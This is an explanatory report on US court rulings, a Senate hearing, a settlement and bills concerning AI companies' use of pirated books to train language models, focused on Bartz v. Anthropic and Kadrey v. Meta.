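# How Congress and the US government reacted to evidence that AI companies trained on pirated books

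## What the courts found about pirated books

In 2025, two copyright lawsuits in the federal district court for Northern California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, produced evidence that AI companies had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites while building their language models. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Llama models. Senators held a hearing on the evidence and members of Congress introduced bills on consent and disclosure, while the Trump administration defended the companies on the wider legal question of whether anyone may train an AI model on copyrighted books without permission. Both sides cite *Bartz* because the judge ruled for Anthropic on training and against it on piracy.

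### How training copies a book

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Judge Vince Chhabria described how such models are trained in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the *Kadrey* ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The developer's software removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. Books are useful for training because they are long, consistent and mostly well written.

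Training on a book means copying it several times. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's *Bartz* ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the steps at Anthropic. Engineers copied each chosen book from the company's stored collection into a training set. They made a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then turned that into sequences of numbers, which were copied repeatedly during training. The authors suing Anthropic argued that the finished model also held a compressed copy of what it had memorised, and Alsup assumed that it did. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made. Customers saw none of these copies because Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing passage.

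Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so the companies needed a defence. They relied on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying and which judges apply case by case. Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act for them to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (novels get more protection than computer code);
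3. how much of the work the defendant copied;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, a judge asks whether the use is transformative, meaning that the copier's purpose differs in kind from the original's. A parody of a song is the usual example. Transformative use favours the defendant but does not settle whether the use is fair, and the Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important.

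The pirated books came from shadow libraries, websites that offer copies of books and articles without the copyright owners' permission. Library Genesis, or LibGen, is one of the largest sources in these cases, and Anna's Archive compiles LibGen and several others. Meta got its copies by torrenting, in which a user's computer downloads a file in pieces from other users' computers, often while sending pieces to others. Sending pieces is called seeding, though the parties in *Kadrey* used that word only for uploads after a download has finished and called uploads during it "leeching". Downloading a work makes a copy, but uploading it may also count as distribution, which copyright law treats as a separate right.

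### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, at the start of 2021, and at least five million pirated copies from LibGen that June. The company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Alsup put the total at over seven million copies and found that Anthropic knew their origin. That total includes duplicates of many titles, such as five copies of *The Herd*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Andrea Bartz.

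Anthropic later grew uneasy about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept the files. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. The company spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Much of the case depended on how many uses Anthropic's copying involved. Anthropic said there was one, training, and that every copy made along the way served that purpose. The authors said there were at least two, because the company had first built a permanent library and only then picked out books for training. Alsup agreed with the authors and ruled on each use separately on 23 June 2025.

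Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative" and thought copying whole books was reasonable given how much text a model needs. The authors had objected that Claude would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed it would, but answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to competing books, and that copyright law does not prevent this.

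The court also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, though on a narrower ground. Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed it, and replaced it with one searchable file that it did not share outside the company.

Alsup ruled that downloading pirated books and keeping them in what he called a "central library" was not fair use, and that all four factors of the test went against Anthropic. The company had planned to keep the files "forever", including those it had decided never to train on, and each took the place of a copy it could have bought. He wrote, "There is no carveout, however, from the Copyright Act for AI companies." He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

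Alsup also doubted that any company could justify downloading from a pirate site a book it could have bought. He described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company trains on the file at once and then deletes it, but said expressly that the case did not depend on that rule. His holding covers pirated books kept as a general library, so a developer that downloaded books, trained on them and then deleted them could argue that the holding does not apply to it.

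### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days later Chhabria ruled on a claim by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz. Meta had at first meant to pay for licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them, but publishers generally did not hold the rights Meta needed, and some did not reply. In spring 2023, after staff had escalated the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on books it had already downloaded from LibGen. It added Anna's Archive in early 2024. In all, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

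Unlike Alsup, Chhabria did not analyze the downloads separately for fair use. He accepted that downloading and training were different acts, but he judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training. Because the training was transformative, he considered the downloading transformative too. He wrote that simply calling the downloading piracy begs the question, because fair use analysis exists to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He would have counted the downloads against Meta if they had helped keep the shadow libraries going, for instance through advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that.

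The two judges differed partly because the facts did. Meta's employees testified that they knew of no download made for anything except training and related tests, while Anthropic kept books it had decided not to use for training. The facts do not explain the whole difference, since Alsup's doubts about pirate sites would also apply to Meta's conduct.

The plaintiffs made two arguments about market harm that failed. They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks. They also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because any copyright owner can claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute. Alsup had also held that authors have no legal claim to the market for training licences.

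Chhabria thought the plaintiffs might have won on market dilution, an argument they hardly made. This disputed theory holds that AI outputs can harm the market for a work by flooding it with competing works, even if they copy no particular work. Chhabria reasoned that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the new book copies nothing. He expected established authors to be fairly safe and unknown ones to suffer most. Meta and a group of law professors argued that only infringing outputs should count, because copyright does not protect authors from lawful competition. Chhabria thought this overlooked the scale of the competition, since one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time it would otherwise take. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren for the same reason.

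Chhabria still ruled for Meta. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and their evidence for it was a few pages in an expert report about AI-generated books on Amazon. They did not show that Llama could write such books, or that anyone would buy one instead of theirs. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, and Chhabria said it shows only that they "made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record for the right one. His remarks on dilution are not binding, including his view that unlicensed training will probably turn out to be illegal in most cases.

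He did not decide whether Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other users, which is known as seeding. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads once a download was complete, but apparently nothing to stop them during the download. The plaintiffs inferred that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded. Meta answered that this would not prove it had uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books. Neither side had asked for a ruling on distribution, so that claim survived. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, lists the lawsuit as active.

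### The settlement and the arithmetic behind it

The Senate hearing fell between the rulings and the settlement:

- **23 and 25 June 2025:** Alsup rules in *Bartz*, and Chhabria in *Kadrey*.
- **July 2025:** A Senate subcommittee holds its hearing. On 17 July Alsup certifies a class action for owners of the pirated books, as the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) records.
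- **Late August 2025:** Anthropic and the authors agree to settle.
- **25 September 2025:** Alsup gives preliminary approval, remarking, according to Courthouse News, "I don't see how you can get a better deal."
- **20 July 2026:** Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gives final approval.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, about $3,000 each, and must also destroy the pirated files. Martínez-Olguín approved these terms in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The list of works is far shorter than seven million because it excludes duplicates and includes only books that have a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time.

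The sum makes sense in light of statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Across the 482,460 works the range is enormous:

| | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
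| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic risked a finding of wilful infringement because Alsup had found that it knew the books were pirated. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that the company cited "inordinate pressure" to settle and potential damages above $1 trillion at a trial due in December 2025. Seven million copies at $150,000 each would come to $1.05 trillion, but statutory damages are calculated per work, regardless of the number of copies, so $72.4 billion is the better figure for the works on the final list.

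None of this money came from the training claim, because Alsup had held that training was fair use. Even if the authors had won that claim, they would not have received a second award for the same books. The statute allows one award per work for all the infringements in a lawsuit, and piracy alone was enough to make the full range of damages available.

Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates a payment of $3,127 per claimed work after legal fees and costs. Authors and publishers typically split this payment in half. Two sets of outside lawyers have appealed over fees, and a class member filed a notice of appeal on 31 August 2026 over the settlement's terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books.

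### What remains undecided

The settlement sets no precedent, and unless an appeal undoes it, no higher court will review Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* on training or piracy. Anthropic's deputy general counsel told the Associated Press in *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) that the 2025 ruling shows "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". That is one trial judge's view. Chhabria criticised it within two days of the ruling, and the Justice Department has since drawn on Alsup's view in defence of OpenAI.

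The owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over later conduct. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that some people outside the settlement have already filed their own suits.

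The settlement also did not establish which pirated books were used to train Claude. Alsup found in 2025 that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that nothing from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Both statements can be true if books from those two collections were used only in unreleased models. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3. The company is paying for having taken and kept pirated books, so news reports that it is paying for having trained Claude on them go beyond the record.

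The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress updated on 17 November, treats the law as unsettled. It cites a count of more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies and warns that other courts may decide differently from Alsup and Chhabria. It reports that the US Copyright Office broadly agrees with Chhabria on market dilution, but that some scholars disagree. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against an AI developer in September 2026, holding that ROSS Intelligence could not claim fair use for copying case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service. But the ROSS product only found and quoted existing legal text, and the court noted that it was not generative AI.

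## The Senate hearing of July 2025

Three weeks after the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the piracy evidence from both cases. The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chaired, met on 16 July 2025 for about 80 minutes. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), lists only two other senators as present: Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and Peter Welch of Vermont, a Democrat on the full committee but not the subcommittee.

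Hawley complained that the government prosecutes individuals for downloading pirated works while large technology companies that do the same get off "scot-free". He called the companies' conduct "the largest intellectual property theft in American history".

### The witnesses

Five witnesses testified under oath, and four sided with the authors. Maxwell Pritt, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, represented the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* and also had clients in lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies. The novelist David Baldacci was part of a class action over his own books. Bhamati Viswanathan teaches copyright law at New England Law in Boston, and Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had studied digital piracy for 25 years. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University who keeps a public list of AI copyright lawsuits, was the only witness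 to defend the argument that training is fair use.

No AI company testified, and nobody spoke for Meta when Pritt set out his case against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025) collects the written submissions, which came from publishers, film studios, news organisations, conservative advocacy groups and others, but not from any AI developer.

### The evidence against Meta

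Pritt told the senators that Meta had pirated well over 200 terabytes of books and articles, which he compared to 20 times the printed collection of the Library of Congress, and had sent more than 40 terabytes to other users. According to his written statement, *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (2025), Meta downloaded over 134 terabytes through Anna's Archive and uploaded over 40 between April and July 2024. The Association of American Publishers, relying on an earlier news report about the same lawsuit, put the downloads through Anna's Archive at 81.7 terabytes or more. All of these figures come from Meta's opponents. Judge Chhabria had not yet decided whether Meta uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books.

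Hawley said the companies had taken "every book and every article ever written" and later spoke of billions of books. His witness, Pritt, gave a much lower estimate of many millions of works, amounting to billions of pages. Pritt also said that Meta's downloads included at least 12 books by members of the subcommittee, three of them by Hawley.

Hawley displayed posters of messages between Meta employees. In one, a researcher wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold". Another employee wrote, "It's the piracy (and us knowing and being accomplices) that's the issue." A third argued that Meta needed to "cut some corners here and there" to keep "the bad guys" from winning. Hawley took "the bad guys" to mean China, but Pritt thought the writer meant OpenAI and other competitors. An engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

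According to Pritt, the last exhibits showed that when Meta began using Anna's Archive in 2024, it ran the torrents through Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing business, so that nobody could trace the seeding to Meta. One employee had asked why they could not use Facebook's own machines. A colleague answered, "avoiding risk of tracing back the seeder from a Facebook server".

These messages came from Meta, but the plaintiffs' lawyers selected and interpreted them. When Hawley asked whether one message showed knowledge of wrongdoing, Pritt replied, "That's certainly what we've argued in the case." Most footnotes in Pritt's written account of Meta cite his own side's court filings. Hawley also said that Meta had trained its model to lie to users about its training data, but he displayed no document to support this.

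Pritt alleged more about Zuckerberg's role than the court had found. Chhabria wrote that Meta decided to train on the pirated books after staff escalated the question to Zuckerberg, and Hawley put that passage on a poster. Pritt wrote that Zuckerberg "himself made the call", citing an internal memo recording that, after the escalation, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3. The words he quoted do not name who approved it, though Zuckerberg is the natural reading. When Hawley asked at the end of the hearing whether Zuckerberg had known and approved, Pritt answered only that the decision "was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg".

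Nearly all the internal evidence came from *Kadrey*, including every message on the posters. *Bartz* supplied the figure of seven million pirated copies and a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive. Pritt said that OpenAI had used LibGen too, but he cited no source for this in his written testimony.

### How both sides used *Bartz*

Durbin cited *Bartz* for its facts. He pointed out that Anthropic had kept its pirated books even after it became less keen to train on them, and added, "I don't get that." He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stated that the company "preferred to steal" books, but those were Judge Alsup's words. Alsup had quoted Amodei as saying that the company wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

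Viswanathan agreed with Alsup's view of pirate sources, which she summed up as "if you're taking it from pirate libraries, no way". Pritt quoted Alsup's line that the Copyright Act has no carve-out for AI companies but did not mention that Alsup had found training on books to be fair use.

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025), Lee argued that Judges Alsup and Chhabria were both right to call training highly transformative, and he quoted Alsup's remark that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He rejected Alsup's doubts about pirate sites as dicta, or non-binding remarks, and preferred Chhabria's approach of judging a download by its ultimate purpose.

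Lee gave several reasons:

- The fair use section of the Copyright Act does not require the defendant to start from a lawfully made copy. Other exceptions in the same Act do, such as the one that lets people resell books they own, so Congress knew how to write that condition.
- In *Harper & Row* (1985), a case about extracts from a stolen manuscript, the Supreme Court weighed the theft along with everything else and did not treat it as decisive.
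- Every fair use involves an unauthorised copy. Alsup never defined "pirated", and if the word covers all unauthorised copies, a ban would reach every dataset of copyrighted works.
- A strict rule would favour rich companies that can afford to buy and scan millions of books, as Anthropic eventually did.

Pritt also cited a 1992 federal appeals ruling, *Atari v. Nintendo*, which stated that a person must possess an authorised copy to invoke fair use. At the hearing he added that fair use presupposes "good faith and fair dealing" under Supreme Court case law. Lee answered that the Court had more recently declined to make bad faith a factor, in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Both men quoted a 2025 report from the US Copyright Office. Pritt used a passage that describes illegal access as an aggravating circumstance, while Lee used one recommending that pirated sources count against fair use "without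 being determinative". The two passages are compatible, and together they support neither Alsup's categorical remark nor the idea that the source of a book is irrelevant.

Lee and Viswanathan each in effect agreed with part of each ruling. Lee sided with Alsup on training and Chhabria on piracy. He attacked Chhabria's remarks on market dilution as an unconstitutional extension of copyright to other people's lawful work. Viswanathan sided with Alsup on piracy and cited Chhabria's concern about dilution with approval.

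She also disputed Chhabria's finding that the plaintiffs had no evidence that Meta's downloads helped the shadow libraries. She said Anna's Archive openly invites AI companies to train on its collection in return for donations or data. Pritt quoted the site's boast that shadow libraries were dying before AI arrived ("Then came AI"). This is evidence that the site benefits from the AI industry, although the site has reasons to exaggerate, and it does not show that Meta gave the site anything.

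### Whether the downloading was a crime

Copyright infringement is usually a matter for private lawsuits. Viswanathan explained that it becomes a crime of the kind the witnesses discussed only if the infringer acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. She thought Meta met both conditions, because the commercial purpose was obvious and the messages showed that employees knew the downloading was illegal and took the question up to Zuckerberg. In her view, it did not matter whether he knew which statute applied, because wilfulness requires only knowing "that what you're doing is wrong".

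Viswanathan was more cautious in her written statement, *Statement of Bhamati Viswanathan* (2025), where she wrote that AI companies are "arguably" engaged in wilful acts that "may rise" to criminal infringement. Her example of a recent prosecution was the 2022 case against two alleged operators of Z-Library, a large shadow library. Running a pirate site is different from downloading from one, so the example does not support Hawley's claim that the government regularly prosecutes people for "exactly the same kind of behavior".

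Durbin asked how the downloads and uploads related to wilfulness. Pritt deferred to the professors on the criminal standard and said only that Meta's conduct was knowing and intentional for the purposes of a civil case. Lee answered that criminal wilfulness requires knowledge that the particular copying is illegal, and that no earlier court had held it illegal to copy from a pirate site for a highly transformative purpose. Lee said that calling the downloads piracy was therefore "begging the question" that the courts had to decide.

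He also pointed out that Chhabria had seen both the employees' messages and advice from Meta's lawyers, and had declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. Lee acknowledged that he did not know all of Chhabria's reasoning. A ruling about the confidentiality of documents also does not establish that nobody committed a crime.

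A criminal case would depend largely on what the law requires an employee to have known. The messages show that employees felt moral discomfort and feared legal trouble. One shared a web page about the probability of being arrested for using torrents. But Pritt wrote that Meta's in-house lawyers had apparently approved the torrenting. Prosecutors could present that approval as proof that the company recognized the legal risk, and Meta could reply that it had sought and followed legal advice on an unsettled question.

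Lee's answer is much stronger for the downloads than for the uploads. Chhabria had treated the downloads as part of a transformative use, but sending pirated books to strangers does not help train a model. When Hawley showed him the message about avoiding tracing, Lee conceded that the uploading "may well be infringement and not fair use". Lee had already noted in writing that Chhabria, in a 2022 case, called it obvious that downloading and distributing music over file-sharing networks is not fair use.

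Viswanathan replied to Lee that even if the conduct was not criminal, companies that knowingly used pirated books should not be able to raise fair use at all. Pritt added that Chhabria had declined to decide whether Meta's piracy was fair use. Chhabria had in fact decided that question for Meta's downloads, though not for its uploads.

The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and none of its officials testified. Hawley nonetheless presented the matter as settled. His office's press release, *Chairman Hawley Exposes Big Tech’s Complicity in Piracy to Train AI Models* (2025), accused AI companies, "namely Meta", of crossing into "corporate crime".

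### Competition with China

Hawley expected the companies' defenders to bring up China. He said in his opening statement that whenever technology companies warn against letting China win, they mean "let us steal everything from you". Lee did bring it up, arguing that Congress and the courts should be careful about restricting training because President Trump had made American leadership in AI a national priority and China planned to lead the world by 2030.

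Durbin, the first to challenge Lee, asked whether he wanted special treatment for a young industry, like the legal immunity Congress once gave internet companies for what their users post. Lee said he did not and was only asking courts to apply existing fair use law. He accepted that AI companies would benefit directly if training were fair use, but argued that the country would benefit too. "And Mr. Baldacci should be prepared to pay the price for that, right?" Durbin asked. Lee suggested that if a model could so easily copy Baldacci's novels, the authors should put that in their lawsuits.

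Hawley then asked whether Baldacci was a US citizen, and Lee agreed that he was. Hawley said that what Lee called the national interest really meant enriching "certain multinational corporations" at the expense of American citizens. Lee deferred to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who had argued that the United States would lose the race with China without fair use for training. Hawley asked if an "unelected AI czar" should decide what rights Americans have. Lee said no, and that he would leave the decision to the courts.

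Hawley's objection was about who would bear the losses, and Lee never fully answered it. A technology can benefit a country while harming some of its citizens, and the benefit does not settle whether the country owes them compensation. Hawley, in turn, did not answer Lee's claim that Chinese developers would train on the books regardless. Lee cited a Chinese court that had indicated training on copyrighted works was permissible if the model did not produce infringing outputs. In a statement printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the publishers' association noted that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had acknowledged training at least one model on material from Anna's Archive.

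That makes the cost of licensing the important question. Competition with China is a poor reason to excuse American companies if paying for books would hardly slow them. Pritt argued that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and staff could afford to pay authors. In August he replied to questions from Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025). He cited a licensing budget of $200 million that Meta had discussed, half of it for books, and company projections of at least $460 billion in AI revenue through 2035. These figures show that Meta could afford licences but not how quickly it could have obtained them, and Chhabria had found that publishers often did not hold the rights Meta wanted.

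### The harm to authors

Smith presented evidence from earlier disputes over piracy. He and two colleagues had reviewed more than 40 peer-reviewed papers for the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2020. They concluded that piracy reduces creators' income and investment in new work, and that enforcing copyright can reverse both effects without stopping legal online businesses from growing.

*Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith* (2025) applied these findings to AI. Smith argued that when a company torrents books, it speeds up other users' downloads, which makes piracy more attractive. He said it also weakens the market for licences, because authors have less bargaining power with a buyer who can take their work for free. He quoted a Meta employee's worry that licensing even "one single book" would undermine the company's plan to rely on fair use. He also feared that AI companies would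 have an incentive to add new books to pirate sites and then take them without a licence.

The older research mostly concerns people who download something they might otherwise have bought. A company training a model differs from these consumers, and the greater threat to authors may come from the text the model produces. Smith acknowledged that he was reasoning from economic principles here. He had no measurements of how AI training on pirated books affected sales.

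Baldacci testified that his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a Baldacci novel, and within seconds it produced three pages with familiar twists and character names. He said he felt as if someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination". He took the outline as proof that ChatGPT had trained on his books, although reviews and plot summaries could have supplied some of the same material. He also believed that AI developers had conceded using at least 44 of his novels. His example concerned OpenAI's product, not Claude or Llama.

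### What the witnesses wanted Congress to do

Hawley and Pritt wanted existing law enforced. The publishers' association asked Congress to direct the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to act against companies that train on pirate collections. It also asked Congress to bar government agencies from buying models trained that way.

Viswanathan's main remedy was licensing. She told the senators that this might not need new legislation, but in her written statement she urged Congress to require AI companies to train only on legally obtained and properly licensed works. Pritt pointed to collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many works and shares out the fees. Durbin had dealt with such a system as part-owner of a restaurant in Illinois. A caller told him he owed money for the songs played there, and he ended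 up making monthly payments to the two organisations that collected for songwriters.

Copyright owners can't easily demand a licence from a company that keeps its training data secret. Welch used his time to promote the TRAIN Act, his bill with the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, which would help owners find out whether an AI developer used their work. Viswanathan and the publishers also asked for disclosure.

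Lee counted 44 pending lawsuits and asked Congress to wait for the appeals courts, and perhaps the Supreme Court, to rule first. In his August reply to Klobuchar, *Written Response to Questions from the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025), he repeated that an unlawfully acquired copy should not automatically rule out fair use. He added that other laws already cover some ways of getting material, such as breaking through a paywall. The film studios' trade association partly agreed with him. It opposed piracy and favoured licensing, but asked Congress not to write special rules for AI training into copyright law, because it trusted courts to apply fair use case by case.

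Near the end of the hearing, Hawley said, "If this isn't infringement, Congress needs to do something." Later that month, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their work without consent.

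## Bills on consent and disclosure for training data

On 21 July 2025, five days after the hearing, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). The bill, S. 2367, would require consent to use personal data as well as creative work. Other members of Congress proposed narrower bills that would only make developers disclose which works they had used.

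### The Hawley–Blumenthal consent bill

*Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, presented S. 2367 as a response to companies "illegally pirating creators' copyrighted works". But the bill's text does not mention piracy. The bill would make anyone liable who commercially collects, uses or "otherwise exploits" a person's "covered data" without that person's express, prior consent. This includes training a generative AI system that the provider sells, licenses or otherwise uses, and producing output that imitates someone's covered data.

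Covered data includes:

- information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, such as location, biometric data or browsing history;
- anything derived from that information, such as a profile of the person's habits;
- copyrighted material that an individual has generated, including books, whether or not anyone has registered the copyright.

The bill would create a private right of action, letting injured people sue in federal or state court without waiting for the government to act. They could also sue anyone who aided and abetted the misuse. Only individuals would have this right. The definition depends on who generated the work, regardless of who owns the copyright, so a novelist who had signed the copyright over to a publisher could apparently sue while the publisher could not.

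Consent would require a clear, affirmative act in advance, freely given and specific to the use. A company could not rely on consent it had obtained by coercion or deception. It also could not make consent a condition of using a product if it wanted more data than the product reasonably needed. If third parties were involved, the company would have to name each one in a separate notice and make sure the person saw and acknowledged it. A link to a privacy policy would not be enough. An AI company that licensed a novel from a publisher would therefore seem to need the novelist's own agreement as well.

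A successful plaintiff would receive the largest of the actual loss, three times the defendant's profits from the use, or $1,000. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees and order the defendant to stop. Many companies' terms of service send disputes to private arbitration or forbid customers to join class actions. For these claims, the bill would void any such clause agreed to before the dispute arose. It would also let states give people stronger protection.

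Hawley exaggerated when he said that AI companies were leaving creators with "zero recourse", since Judge Alsup had certified the class action against Anthropic under existing law four days earlier. Blumenthal focused more on privacy and argued that people needed their own legal tools so they were not "relying on government enforcement alone".

Business groups generally oppose enforcement through private lawsuits. In comments that July on privacy legislation, though not on S. 2367 specifically, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it preferred enforcement by government agencies and warned that private lawsuits could be abused and raise prices. *Fair use or free ride*, an analysis from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, predicted an "uphill climb" for S. 2367 because deregulation and competition dominated the debate in Washington.

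The Congressional Research Service reports that commentators disagree about whether developers could find and ask so many people. The Copyright Office considers voluntary licensing feasible in some cases and points out that developers have already trained some AI systems entirely on licensed or public domain works. S. 2367 would require more than many of the licensing schemes under discussion. An opt-out system, for instance, would not satisfy the bill, because an author who says nothing has not taken the affirmative act it requires.

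### The effect on fair use

*Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025), an article by the law firm Miller Canfield in the National Law Review, claims that S. 2367 would in effect make the fair use defence "meaningless". For an author suing under the bill, that is nearly right. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but the bill would create a separate wrong and lists consent as the only defence. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its use was fair and so the book was not "protected by copyright", because a fair use leaves the book's copyright intact. Anthropic could therefore win the training claim in *Bartz* again on fair use and still owe the authors damages under the bill for the same training.

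Fair use would still be a defence in ordinary copyright lawsuits. Publishers, film studios and other companies could not sue under S. 2367, so they would have to rely on the Copyright Act. Damages under the Act can also be much larger, because its statutory damages apply to each work infringed, while the bill's $1,000 minimum appears to apply per person, however many books that person has written.

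Developers could also argue that the First Amendment requires some exception to the bill, since the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright law's safeguards for free speech. The bill's breadth would help them, because its wording is not confined to AI. Read literally, it would make a newspaper critic liable for quoting a novel without the novelist's permission. Judges would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the sponsors did not provide one.

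### The TRAIN Act

Authors can't refuse consent to a use they don't know about, or sue over it. According to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Peter Welch's office, copyright owners have no reliable way to find out whether an AI company trained on their work. Welch reintroduced the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) in the Senate as S. 2455 on 24 July 2025, with Blackburn, Hawley and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 7209, in January 2026.

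The bill would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena. The owner would have to swear to that belief, but would not need to produce evidence, file a lawsuit or have registered the copyright. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge first reviewing the request.

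The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works that it had used in training, or records that identified them with certainty. The owner would have to keep this material confidential and could not ask about anyone else's work.

If the developer failed to comply with the subpoena, the court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The owner could also use the ordinary remedies for defying a subpoena. An owner who asked for a subpoena in bad faith would risk court sanctions.

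The presumption covers only copying, so a developer could still argue fair use. It would have added little to *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, where the parties disputed whether the copying was lawful. The subpoena would be more useful to an author still deciding whether to sue. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the Authors Guild, the Recording Academy and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill.

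Developers have some reason to worry about the volume of requests, since a company that trained on millions of books could receive a subpoena from every author who suspected it of using their work. The bill also does not require companies to keep records of training data, so a company with poor records might be unable to answer.

### The CLEAR Act

Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 10 February 2026 as S. 3813. It would require anyone who used a dataset to train or release a generative AI model to file a notice with the head of the Copyright Office, even if no one had asked for it. The notice would have to include "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the dataset and, if the dataset was publicly available online, its web address.

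The notice would be due at least 30 days before the developer released the model or used it commercially, even internally. Developers of models already in use when the law took effect would have until 30 days after the Copyright Office issued its regulations. The office would publish every notice in an online database. The duty would cover only works with a registered copyright and some older sound recordings, so a developer could leave out unregistered writing.

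A copyright owner could sue a developer that used a work without filing the notice. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure to file, but the money would go to the Copyright Office. The owner could recover legal fees and obtain an order barring the developer from using the work until it filed the notice.

The bill caps these penalties at $2.5 million a year per developer, one six-hundredth of Anthropic's settlement. The order to stop would be a bigger risk for a large company, especially if the company had to withdraw a model to comply. But the company could end the order by filing the notice, and filing would not require it to pay any author.

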